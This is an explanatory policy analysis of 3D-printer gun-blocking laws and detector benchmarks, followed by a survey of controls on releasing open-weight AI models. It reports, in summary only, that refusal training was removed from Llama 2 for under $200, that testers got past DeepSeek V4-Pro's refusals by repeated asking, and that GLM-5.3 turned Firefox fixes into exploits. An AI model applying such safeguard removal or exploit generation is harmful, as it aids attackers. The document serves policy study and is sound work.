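A slicer is software that cuts a 3D design, or model, into layers. It produces G-code, a list of simple instructions such as moving the nozzle from one point to another while pushing out plastic. In an example from EFF (2026), the G-code for a plain rectangular part was 173,490 lines long. The printer carries out the lines in order, and nothing in them identifies the object.

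To block gun printing, a detection program checks each file before printing starts. It compares the file with a library of known gun designs, or passes it to a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to tell gun parts from other objects. If the file resembles a gun part closely enough, the printer refuses the job. Someone has to set that threshold, and a stricter setting catches more gun parts but also refuses more harmless objects.

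The printer's firmware, the software built into the machine, could check the G-code as it arrives. Alternatively, the slicer could check the model before producing any G-code, and the printer would reject G-code from any other program.

EFF argues that the firmware option is impractical because the small computers inside many printers cannot rebuild a shape from G-code. Those printers would have to upload every file to a remote server, where others could see what people make. EFF therefore expects many manufacturers to make their printers accept only files cryptographically signed by a single slicer. Owners would depend on the manufacturer's software and might lose the use of the printer if the company went out of business.

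### New York's law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget. It will ban the sale of printers without blocking technology, but only if a panel of experts finds the technology feasible. Under the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), state agencies and the State University of New York must convene the panel within 90 days of the section taking effect. The panel then has a year to recommend minimum standards, and the Division of Criminal Justice Services has nine months to turn them into rules. The ban begins a year after that, so it should start in 2029 if everyone uses the time allowed. If the panel reports that blocking is not feasible, the state does not have to write rules until the panel decides otherwise.

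The law defines a "three-dimensional printer" to include machines that cut material away under computer control, such as the milling machines in many factories. The technology must block whole guns, unfinished frames and receivers, "major" gun components, and conversion devices, which turn a semi-automatic gun into a machine gun. The state may also build a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer manufacturers and software developers.

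The ban is in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) and applies to anyone who sells or delivers a printer in the state, including online sellers who ship there. The attorney general can ask a court to stop unlawful sales, and people harmed by a violation can sue. A penalty of $5,000 per product applies only to a "gun industry member", a term from another part of state law, so an ordinary electronics shop would face it only if it meets that definition.

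The only exemption is for buyers who hold both a state gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence, and the attorney general must confirm both in writing before the sale. A company that makes aircraft parts is not exempt. According to EFF, the draft required sellers to hand over every machine in person, which would have been hardest on rural buyers, but legislators dropped that requirement.

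### What California passed and what it removed

California's AB 2047 was at first stricter than New York's law. According to the summaries in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), early versions would have required the state to certify each detection program, but by June 2026 manufacturers were to vouch for their own printers instead. Legislators also lowered the standard for resisting evasion. EFF notes that an earlier version required the software to defeat a technically skilled user, while the June version required it only to make foreseeable attempts at evasion much less likely to succeed.

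In August the Senate removed most of what remained of the bill. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes the June version, and GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces the text Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 26 September.

| | Bill in June 2026 | Law signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the sales ban | 1 December 2029 | One year after state guidance, which depends on an ASTM standard |
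| Accuracy | State must set acceptable rates of false alarms and misses | State must set minimum performance standards, with no mention of error rates |
| Proof that a model complies | Manufacturer's declaration and a public list | State may require a declaration |
| Penalty | Up to $25,000 per violation | None in the law itself |
| Disabling the lock in order to make guns | A crime | Not mentioned |
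| Printers made only for certain industries | Exempt | Covered, unless the state adds an exemption |
| Printers used only for film and theatre props | Exempt if made for and sold only to prop studios | Exempt |
| Private resale of older printers | Exempt | Covered, unless the state adds an exemption |

ASTM International is a private body that writes voluntary technical standards for industry. By July 2027 the California Department of Justice must start checking every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue guidance or regulations, and the ban starts a year later. If the department found such a standard in July 2027 and took the full 24 months, the ban would begin in mid-2030. A standard published just before July 2029 could delay the ban until 2032. If ASTM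 has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban will probably never begin.

Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026), which opposes the bill, reported in August that ASTM had nothing of the kind. It speculated that senators knew blocking would not work but did not want voters to see them oppose a gun law, so they left it to ASTM to kill the bill. That may be true of some senators, but a more charitable reading is that the legislature responded to doubts about feasibility by refusing to require the technology until an outside body had shown that it works.

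According to Tom's Hardware's *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, the law regulates sale and transfer, not ownership or use, so owners can go on using existing printers unaltered. But the final text drops the June exemption for private resale. Read literally, it would stop an owner from selling an old printer second-hand once the ban took effect, unless the department made an exception. New York's ban on selling or delivering an unlocked machine has the same effect.

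### Columbia's test of four detectors

Both laws depend on whether software can recognise a disguised gun part. The most direct test is *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing*, by Columbia University's Geometry and the City Lab. The lab started with 28 designs for devices that convert Glock pistols into machine guns, then made altered copies that would still print. Some were repositioned or had a slightly rougher surface. Others had the same shape stored differently in the file, and some contained faulty data that might crash a poorly written checker.

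This produced about 9,200 device files, which the lab used alongside about 4,400 harmless files of scanned everyday objects and mechanical parts. It kept roughly 4,000 device files and 1,000 harmless files out of training for the final test.

| Detector | How it works | Score (AUC) | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric signature | Compares how surfaces would vibrate | 1.0000 | 107 milliseconds |
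| Image classifier | Views the object from many angles | 0.9989 | 119 milliseconds |
| Point classifier | Samples points across the surface | 0.9938 | 46 milliseconds |
| File hashing | Looks for an exact copy of a known file | 0.50 | 1 millisecond |

The score, called the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen gun part as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless object. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

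File hashing did no better than guessing. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from the exact contents of a file. Any change to the file, even one that leaves the object's shape the same, produces a different code that matches nothing on the list. The lab calls hashing the industry's status quo, which may explain some of the pessimism about blocking. Hashing could still stop a beginner who downloads a well-known file and prints it unchanged, but the test did not measure how common such beginners are.

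The geometric signature avoids this weakness by ignoring the file and describing the shape. Each surface has natural vibrations, much as a bell has overtones, and they satisfy the equation

Δf = −λf

Here f is the pattern of a vibration across the surface, Δ (the Laplace–Beltrami operator) measures how f at each point differs from its average nearby, and λ sets the pitch. A closed surface allows only certain values of λ, and the list of these values serves as its fingerprint. Moving or turning the object leaves the list unchanged, because distances along the surface stay the same. Doubling the object's size divides every λ by four, which a program can correct for. Storing the same surface in a different way hardly changes the list.

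This method raised no false alarms on the 1,000 harmless files and missed 2 of about 4,000 devices. It and both classifiers stayed at about 99% accuracy or higher against every disguise. The lab ran everything on a laptop, so a check in the slicer would not need a remote server, which would remove one of EFF's objections. But a detector on the owner's computer is easier to study and defeat than one on a company's server.

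### Known designs and new ones

The lab concludes that "the technology is there", but EFF maintains that there is "no world where the mandated technology actually works as intended". In *3D Printer Surveillance* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier sympathised with the policy's aims but wrote that it "just won't work". He compared it to digital rights management, the locks meant to stop people copying films and music, because both try to prevent a general-purpose computer from doing one specific thing.

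These positions conflict less than they appear to. The Columbia detectors recognised designs that were already in their catalogue, including disguised copies. All 4,000 test devices came from the same 28 designs, so the near-perfect score measures resistance to disguise, not detection of new designs. The lab concedes that the detectors would miss a truly new design and calls such designs the most likely form of evasion in practice. EFF is mainly concerned with people who redesign a part or finish it by hand after printing. It adds that one skilled designer is enough to defeat detection, because anyone can print the new file once it is online.

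Slight changes to a file defeat hashing, but the better detectors caught nearly all of the several kinds of slight change the lab tried. EFF therefore goes too far when it claims that such changes, which require very little skill, will get past detection. To get past the better detectors, an evader would have to change the shape substantially and still end up with a working part, which takes more skill.

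Schneier's comparison is stronger on how fast a single workaround spreads than on how long it lasts. A film stays unlocked once its lock is removed, but a state can add a new gun design to the library, after which updated printers would refuse it. The effect would depend on how long each new design circulated before the update and how many owners installed it. New York's law allows the state to keep its library up to date, while California's leaves updates to the standards.

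Part of the disagreement is that detectors check an object's shape, which doesn't always reveal its purpose, since a weapon part and a household object can have the same shape. *‘It’s not going to work’* (Lieb, 2026) quotes Rory Mir of EFF, who mentions harmless pipes and an S-shaped wall hanger that might resemble a conversion part. 3D Printing Industry reports a similar objection from a member of the Open Source Hardware Association, who said a gun component can look strikingly like part of a door hinge.

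The lab's methods may not work equally well on other gun parts, although the lab expects them to once it has the data. A conversion device has to fit a particular pistol, which limits how much anyone can change its shape, whereas a barrel is close to a plain tube. New York's law covers "major" components of every sort, so detection there is harder than in the lab's test. California's narrower wording, which names firearms and conversion devices, is closer to what the lab tested.

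People in the industry are also divided. A manager at Physna, which develops shape-search software, told Lieb that the technique "is mature" and ready for this use. Bill Decker, the executive chairman of the Association of 3D Printing, said his association supported both states' legislation, but he called it "more of a political statement than anything else". Decker's doubts probably deserve more weight, because his association supports the legislation, while Physna could profit from a mandate.

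### Counting the false alarms

The lab's zero false alarms in 1,000 files do not show that the detector would never refuse a lawful print, because a detector with a small error rate could pass the same test by luck. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the probability of no false alarms in 1,000 harmless files is (1 − f)^1,000, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.3%. The test therefore rules out rates much above 0.3%, but not lower ones.

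An error rate of 0.3% matters because almost nobody prints gun parts. Suppose that people print a million objects, of which ten are gun parts, and that the detector catches all ten. It would also refuse 0.3% of the other 999,990, or about 3,000 lawful prints. Only one refusal in 300 would involve a gun part. In general,

share of refusals that are correct = (G × s) / (G × s + L × f)

where G is the number of gun parts, s the share of them that the detector catches, L the number of lawful prints, and f the false-alarm rate. When L is vastly larger than G, the result depends almost entirely on f.

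| False-alarm rate | Lawful prints refused per million | Share of refusals that are gun parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.84% | about 18,400 | 0.05% |
| 0.3% | about 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 9% |

The top row shows that a highly accurate classifier can still be useless for this job. *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier, trained on 61,340 small images of guns and other objects, that was right 98.16% of the time. If it made errors on harmless objects at the same overall rate, it would refuse 18,400 lawful prints to find ten gun parts.

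The bottom row is the Columbia lab's target for real use, a false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that a detector meets this target, the lab would need to test it on about 30,000 harmless files with no false alarms. The lab acknowledges that it would need 10 to 100 times more data to guarantee its target rates, and it expects to reach those rates with ordinary university computers.

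The figure of ten gun parts in a million is invented, because nobody knows the real number. If there were 1,000, about a quarter of refusals would be correct even at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. The number of wrongful refusals also depends on how much people print. Decker estimated that there were over 3 million 3D printers in the world. If every printer had the lock and made one object a week, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would mean about 470,000 wrongful refusals a year, and the lab's target rate would mean about 16,000.

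A detector that wrongly refuses a file would probably refuse it every time, and people who print pipes, brackets or toy guns would get refusals far more often than people who print vases. The Columbia test used everyday objects and mechanical parts that were not chosen to resemble weapons, so it may understate the problem for people who print weapon-like objects. A refused print is a mild harm compared with a wrongful arrest, as long as the printer does not report its owner to anyone. An owner who could get a quick human review would lose little, but California's law has no procedure for contesting a refusal.

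### Why banknotes are easier

Supporters of blocking can point to colour photocopiers as a precedent, since many will not copy banknotes. In 2002, after a copier rejected his euro notes, Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, worked out one of the ways copiers identify banknotes. The notes carried a pattern of small rings, which the machine could detect without having to recognise the note itself.

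Banknotes are unusually easy for copiers to detect. The central bank wants copiers to recognise its notes and can print a mark on them for that purpose. The number of designs is limited, and they rarely change. Almost nobody prints the ring pattern by accident, so f is close to zero. Above all, a counterfeiter cannot redesign the note to avoid detection, because a banknote that looks different will not fool a shopkeeper.

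Gun parts have none of the advantages that make banknotes easy to recognise. Designers of gun parts want to avoid detection and will not add a mark, so software has to identify the parts from their shape alone. A part that looks different can still work, and EFF notes that guns, unlike paper currency, are not one highly specific design. New designs also appear continually. The comparison with banknotes is fairer for hashing and for recognising known blueprints, where the library of designs corresponds to the set of notes, but the library would need constant additions.

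### Getting the lock into people's printers

A perfect detector would still do nothing on a machine that did not have it. For blocking, c in the formula for harm prevented is roughly

c = s × m

where s is the share of gun parts that the detector catches in practice, new designs included, and m is the share of would-be gun-makers whose printer has a working lock. If s is 90% and m is 20%, the rule blocks 18% of them. Making the detector perfect would raise that only to 20%, but doubling the number of locked machines would raise it to 36%. Most of the argument about blocking has been over s, while m may matter more for many years.

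The share of locked printers, m, would start low because neither state requires owners to add a lock to a printer they already have. The bans will not begin before about 2029, so people also have several years to buy a printer without a lock. The share would then rise slowly as older printers broke down. The limits on resale would help a little, but private sales would be hard to police.

Owners may also be able to replace the firmware. Many printers already work with independent slicers and free software, and a lock that depends on the manufacturer's program works only while the owner uses that program. The June version of California's bill would have punished people who disabled the lock in order to make guns. The final law does not, though making the gun remains illegal. New York's panel must recommend safeguards against circumvention. Stronger safeguards would raise m and make the law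 more effective, but they would also stop lawful owners from repairing or improving their machines.

A New Yorker could also buy an unlocked printer in a neighbouring state and drive it home, since the ban covers only sales and deliveries inside New York. But manufacturers sell nationwide and may not want to make a separate model for New York and California. Syracuse Law Review expects the size of those two states to push manufacturers towards including the lock everywhere, and EFF fears the same. That would make it much harder to avoid the lock by buying in another state, but it would also impose the lock on buyers whose legislatures never voted for it.

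Supporters expect locked printers to deter casual gun-makers by making guns harder to make, as California's rules on gun kits apparently did. Those rules took an easy product away from buyers, but anyone with an unlocked printer can still print guns, so the locks will start to matter only once locked printers are common.

Blocking is more likely to work on printers that don't belong to the people using them. Everytown urges schools, libraries and community workshops to put software restrictions on their machines, and the Columbia lab reports that schools and universities are considering this though no law requires it. These owners control the firmware, so m is close to 1, and a teacher can look at a refused object and overrule a false alarm. However, the teenagers police caught in San Diego and San Jose had their guns and parts at home.

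## Stopping developers from publishing model weights

Governments can act before an AI model's weights are released, whereas a printer lock has to recognise gun files that have been in circulation since 2013. Until a developer publishes the weights, nobody outside the company has a copy unless someone steals one, and the state has a single, identifiable firm to deal with. A rule at this point can be very effective against the developer it covers. But developers in other countries publish models that are almost as good, so the rule mostly delays public access to that level of capability.

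### Why nobody can reverse a release

A developer can delete the page that offers its weights, but it cannot recall the copies that people have saved or altered. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) collects studies of how cheaply users can remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. In one study, researchers removed it from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing. Sometimes users don't need to alter the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but testers got past this by asking a few more times.

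A test before release therefore covers only one of the many versions of a model that will soon exist. Toh and Jain argue that a good result for the original gives a regulator little information about the altered versions. Users can also connect an unaltered copy to new tools, which may let it do more than the testers saw. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

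Lawful users benefit from the same permanence, as AISI notes, because no provider can change or withdraw a model that they depend on.

### Ways to control a release

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, described several possible restrictions in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which can be grouped into four types.

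| Control | What the developer does | Who decides | When the weights become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright bar | Keeps the weights of any model above a threshold | Whoever sets the threshold | Only if the threshold changes |
| Permit after testing | Submits the model for testing | Regulator, on the testers' advice | After approval |
| Staged release | Offers hosted access first, then gives weights to selected groups | Developer, or a regulator at each stage | When the earlier stages reveal no serious harm |
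| Export licence | Applies before sending weights abroad | Trade ministry | After the licence, since foreigners can use a public download |

An outright ban is the easiest option to enforce, because officials only have to check whether a model exceeds the threshold. It also gives up the most benefits. The NTIA expected broad restrictions to reduce outside scrutiny of models, slow safety research and push talent and investment to other countries. A threshold based on size would also miss some harms. People make sexual images of children with image models well below 10 billion parameters, the minimum size in the NTIA's definition of a powerful model.

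A permit is more selective, but it works only as well as the tests behind it. Toh and Jain propose that independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, judge the evidence. They think the most important test for an open-weight model is whether its safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away. Testers also need access to the model before its weights are published. AISI planned to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open models once its weights were public, when a bad result could warn people but not prevent publication.

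Staged release lets a developer learn from real users, who try things that testers did not think of. But while the developer hosts the model, it can't see what people will do after they remove the safeguards. Anthropic's vetted access to Mythos resembles the first stage of a staged release, without a last stage in which anyone can download the weights.

An export licence is in practice a permit for any public download, even if the developer only wants users at home.

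### American and European rules

According to Toh and Jain, the NTIA concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and act if they became more dangerous.

Two years later, a draft order for President Trump proposed 90 days of mandatory testing before release, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but the administration scrapped that version in May 2026. The order he signed in June asks developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* points out that the order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or permit for publishing a model, though firms may feel they have little choice but to take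 part.

The detailed scheme, which officials finished by August, apparently leaves out open weights. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, and that it disclaims any restriction on open models after their release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also report the exemption. Outsiders can't check the wording because the White House had still not published the scheme in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, which also reports that neither the government nor the companies have to disclose results.

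The United States therefore tests closed models, which a provider could still withdraw, and exempts open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. One reason to do so is that many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese firms, which are unlikely to hand them to the US government for a month. Closed models also reach a given level of capability first, so testing them gives some warning of what open models will be able to do later. But testing a closed model with its safeguards on doesn't show what an open model can do without them.

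The European Union's AI Act does not require developers to get permission before publishing model weights. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. Developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to provide this documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and summarise the training data. A licence like Kimi K3's, which requires large sellers to make a separate agreement, may not qualify. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed.

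The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). This threshold can miss strong open models, because their developers often train them with relatively little computing. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, though the estimate is uncertain. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

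### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The draft would ban exports of 6 of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The ban would cover AI tools for creating malicious code if the tools meet certain technical thresholds.

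A model's "core technology", including its weights and source code, would need a licence if training took at least 10^26 FLOP, if the model has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's top ten on certain measures at the time of export. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes the size and ranking tests as applying only to models trained on "important data", such as information that could endanger national security if it leaked. Jincheng Tongda & Neal lists models trained on important data as a separate category and treats the three tests as alternatives, which seems the better reading.

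The size test matters most for open weights today. Epoch AI estimates that V4-Pro used about a tenth of the computing threshold in the first test, but the size test would cover Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A fixed size threshold would cover more models every year unless officials raised it, and the ministry's spokesperson promised to remove outdated technologies from the list. The ranking test would only delay exports, because a model leaves the top ten when enough others overtake it.

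Much would stay free. The table follows Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, and The Straits Times.

| What a Chinese developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through an app, a website or their own software | Outside the controls |
| Offers a small version that runs on the user's device | Outside the controls |
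| Installs it on its own servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Gives the weights to a foreign cloud company | Licence |
| Publishes the weights for everyone | Licence, with automatic approval proposed |
| Continues to offer weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

Taken literally, this makes it easier to give the weights to the whole world than to one foreign company. That is odd for a rule against misuse, since a cloud company can monitor its customers. It makes more sense if China also wants to control valuable technology while keeping the influence that its open models bring. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, an opinion article in the state-run Global Times, says that open-source developers would get approval as soon as they file.

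If approval really is automatic, the rule is only a duty to notify the government, but if officials can hold up a filing, it is a permit requirement that would give the Chinese state a say over many of the world's strongest open-weight models. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026), Shivam reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what the fast procedure would mean in practice. Colville also warned that the new paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships with global cloud providers.

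The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministry had apparently not issued a final list by early December. Akin wrote on 20 November that the scope of the controls was still unsettled. Under the part in force since 16 October, exporters must register any transfer of a listed technology beforehand, giving the recipient, destination and intended use. Jincheng Tongda & Neal says this includes licensing a model's weights to a foreign user, but that registering is not the same as getting a permit.

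Companies have responded before any ban takes effect. Alibaba kept back the weights of its newest Qwen model, and Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. The draft may not explain all of this, since Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published the weights in August, two months before the ministry's announcement.

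### How far open models lag

The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how much time any rule could gain. Several groups have measured it in different ways.

| Measured by | What it tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined score on many benchmarks | The best on each day | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
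| AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Up to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Combined score on hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

For its overall figure, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then looked back for the latest date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treated the open model as level if it won in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

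AISI found that on short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. AISI also ran models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far on that network as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on this result because it used few such networks, and they had no defenders responding to the attack.

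CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as the same February model that AISI matched it with on short tasks, which makes the four-month figure more convincing.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026, but Epoch AI put it at 6 to 7 months in October. The difference may come from the tests. It could also reflect the unusually large jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. AISI warned that open models might not repeat that jump on the same schedule.

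### What a delay is worth

A lag of four months does not mean that a rule buys four months. The gain depends on who else is about to publish. Suppose that a closed model gains a dangerous ability in month 0. A regulated lab would publish an open-weight model with the same ability in month 4, and an unregulated lab would do so in month 7. Then

delay = 7 − 4 = 3 months

If the unregulated lab would publish in month 5, the rule delays public access to the weights by one month. If it would publish in month 3, there is no delay, and the regulated lab has lost its release for no benefit.

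The calculation assumes that the rule does not change what the unregulated lab does. Labs learn from each other's published models, so a lab that loses access to a rival's weights might take until month 8 or 9. The rule could also speed up the unregulated lab if researchers and investors moved there, as the NTIA feared.

By this reasoning, the country with the leading open-weight developers can gain the most time by restricting publication. An American ban would gain little time while Chinese firms are ahead, and the Chinese draft rules would gain little if regulators approve public releases immediately. Rules in both countries would gain more time than rules in either alone, because fewer unregulated labs would be close behind.

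Suppose criminals would use the model to do $10 million of damage a month. Delaying its release by three months would prevent $30 million of damage. If defenders used that time to remove half of the weaknesses the model could exploit, the delay would also prevent $5 million of damage a month after the release, for as long as their repairs held. With these invented figures, the second benefit exceeds the first after six months, so much of the value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. Lawful users would also go without the model for those three months.

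Defenders could use the best hosted models to find and fix flaws in their own systems, replace old software that nobody maintains, and deliver fixes faster. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users, so an attacker could study them to learn what was broken. A browser maker could probably shorten that delay within three months, but hospitals and small firms would find it harder. Three months is also very little time to develop a vaccine or treatment for a biological threat.

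Some cybersecurity defenders want to use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to guard against them all.

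Withholding weights would have hurt defenders in the Hugging Face case, because a rule that delayed GLM-5.2 would also have delayed the defence. Hosted models are often a good substitute, but a provider may refuse security work that looks like an attack, or lose the right to serve the model, as happened with Fable 5. Papadatos's point is stronger for organisations with no security staff, which are unlikely to run their own model.

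### Marginal risk

Opponents of restrictions say that a model should count as dangerous only for what it adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Marginal risk is the increase in harm that a release causes beyond what people could already do:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

A model that explains how a disease spreads adds little risk if a search engine gives the same explanation, even if the model looks alarming in a test. An assessor should therefore identify a specific threat, work out how serious it already is and how well existing defences handle it, and only then ask what the open model changes. Without this comparison, a regulator could justify banning almost any useful tool, since nearly all of them help somebody do harm. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time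 was too limited to say how much risk open models added.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 shows why it matters to compare a new model with the open models people can already download. In OpenAI's tests of hands-on knowledge relevant to biological weapons, this open-weight model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, according to Zhang. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well, which weakens the case for withholding gpt-oss-120b, because someone with bad intentions could already have downloaded a similar model. OpenAI's researchers still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, and the company published the weights.

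Critics reply that the answer depends on what the model is compared with. gpt-oss-120b added little relative to other open models, but more relative to web searches alone. Zhang notes that assessors often struggle to agree on what would have happened without the release.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose a beginner using the best open model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task, and ten labs in turn publish models that each add two percentage points. Every lab can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the chance has tripled to 30%. A regulator could avoid this by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what was available in a given year, but it would eventually hold the last lab responsible for risks its rivals had created.

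A third reply is that evidence is missing. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the NTIA that the small studies available in 2024 had not tested how much a model deliberately trained on virology would help someone make a biological weapon. A finding of no measurable added risk may just mean that nobody has run the right experiment. The added risk could also be larger than a lab measured if people remove a model's safeguards or give it better tools after release.

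These replies weaken marginal risk as a reason never to act, but any permit system should still consider it, including when estimating the benefit of a delay. If a rival will publish an equally capable model three months later, publishing now adds roughly three months' worth of harm, unless the earlier release helps the rival or leaves defenders less prepared. The argument for restriction is therefore strongest for a model well ahead of every other open model and weak for one that only matches them. A threshold of two trillion parameters does not distinguish between these cases, but a top-ten ranking does so somewhat better.

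### Limiting what the weights know

A developer can also remove text on a dangerous subject from a model's training data before training it and publishing the weights. Users can undo training that makes a model refuse requests, but this method, called data filtering, aims to leave no dangerous knowledge in the model for them to recover. Because the limit is in the weights themselves, it applies to every copy.

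Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training data. This cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). But Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement, and the public still got a model that was much better at hacking.

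Hacking skills may be especially hard to filter out of training data, because much of hacking is reading code, noticing mistakes and writing programs, which a model also learns from ordinary software. Removing more of that material would make the model worse at its main commercial use and less useful to defenders, who look for the same flaws. Some dangerous knowledge in biology is easier to remove because it depends more on specialised facts that appear in relatively few documents.

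Removing text about biological threats from training data gave better results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered this way, then tried to restore the knowledge by training them further on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this further training, far more than models protected by other methods, and were no worse at unrelated tasks.

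Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in that study. A larger model may be able to work out missing facts from related ones, so the result may not apply to Kimi K3. A determined group with enough computing power and the right documents could also train for longer. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing hacking material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but that no method could eliminate the risk.

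O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. A filter is therefore likely to hinder a beginner who has only the model more than it hinders a group that already has the documents.

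## Banning AI models that are already public

A government can still ban an AI model after its release. It can't recall the copies, so it has to act on the companies that people use to find or run the model. American officials spent much of 2026 debating such a ban on Chinese open-weight models but had not adopted one by early December. Rules against published models have gone further for a much narrower class, those built to make sexual images of real people or of children.

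### Who is still within reach

| Control point | What a rule could require | Whom it affects | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that share model files, such as Hugging Face | Delete the model and its altered versions | People who look in the usual place | People who have a copy or find one elsewhere |
| Cloud companies | Stop running the model for customers | People whose own computers are too small for it | Users of small models and of foreign clouds |
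| Companies that build products on the model | Stop using it, or disclose that they do | Firms with customers, lawyers and auditors | Individuals, criminals and foreign firms |
| Public buyers | Refuse products that contain it | Government agencies and their contractors | Everybody else |

Cloud companies matter most for the biggest models. Kimi K3 would fill about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter. A home connection of 100 megabits a second could download that in about 31 hours, but running the model would require a data centre.

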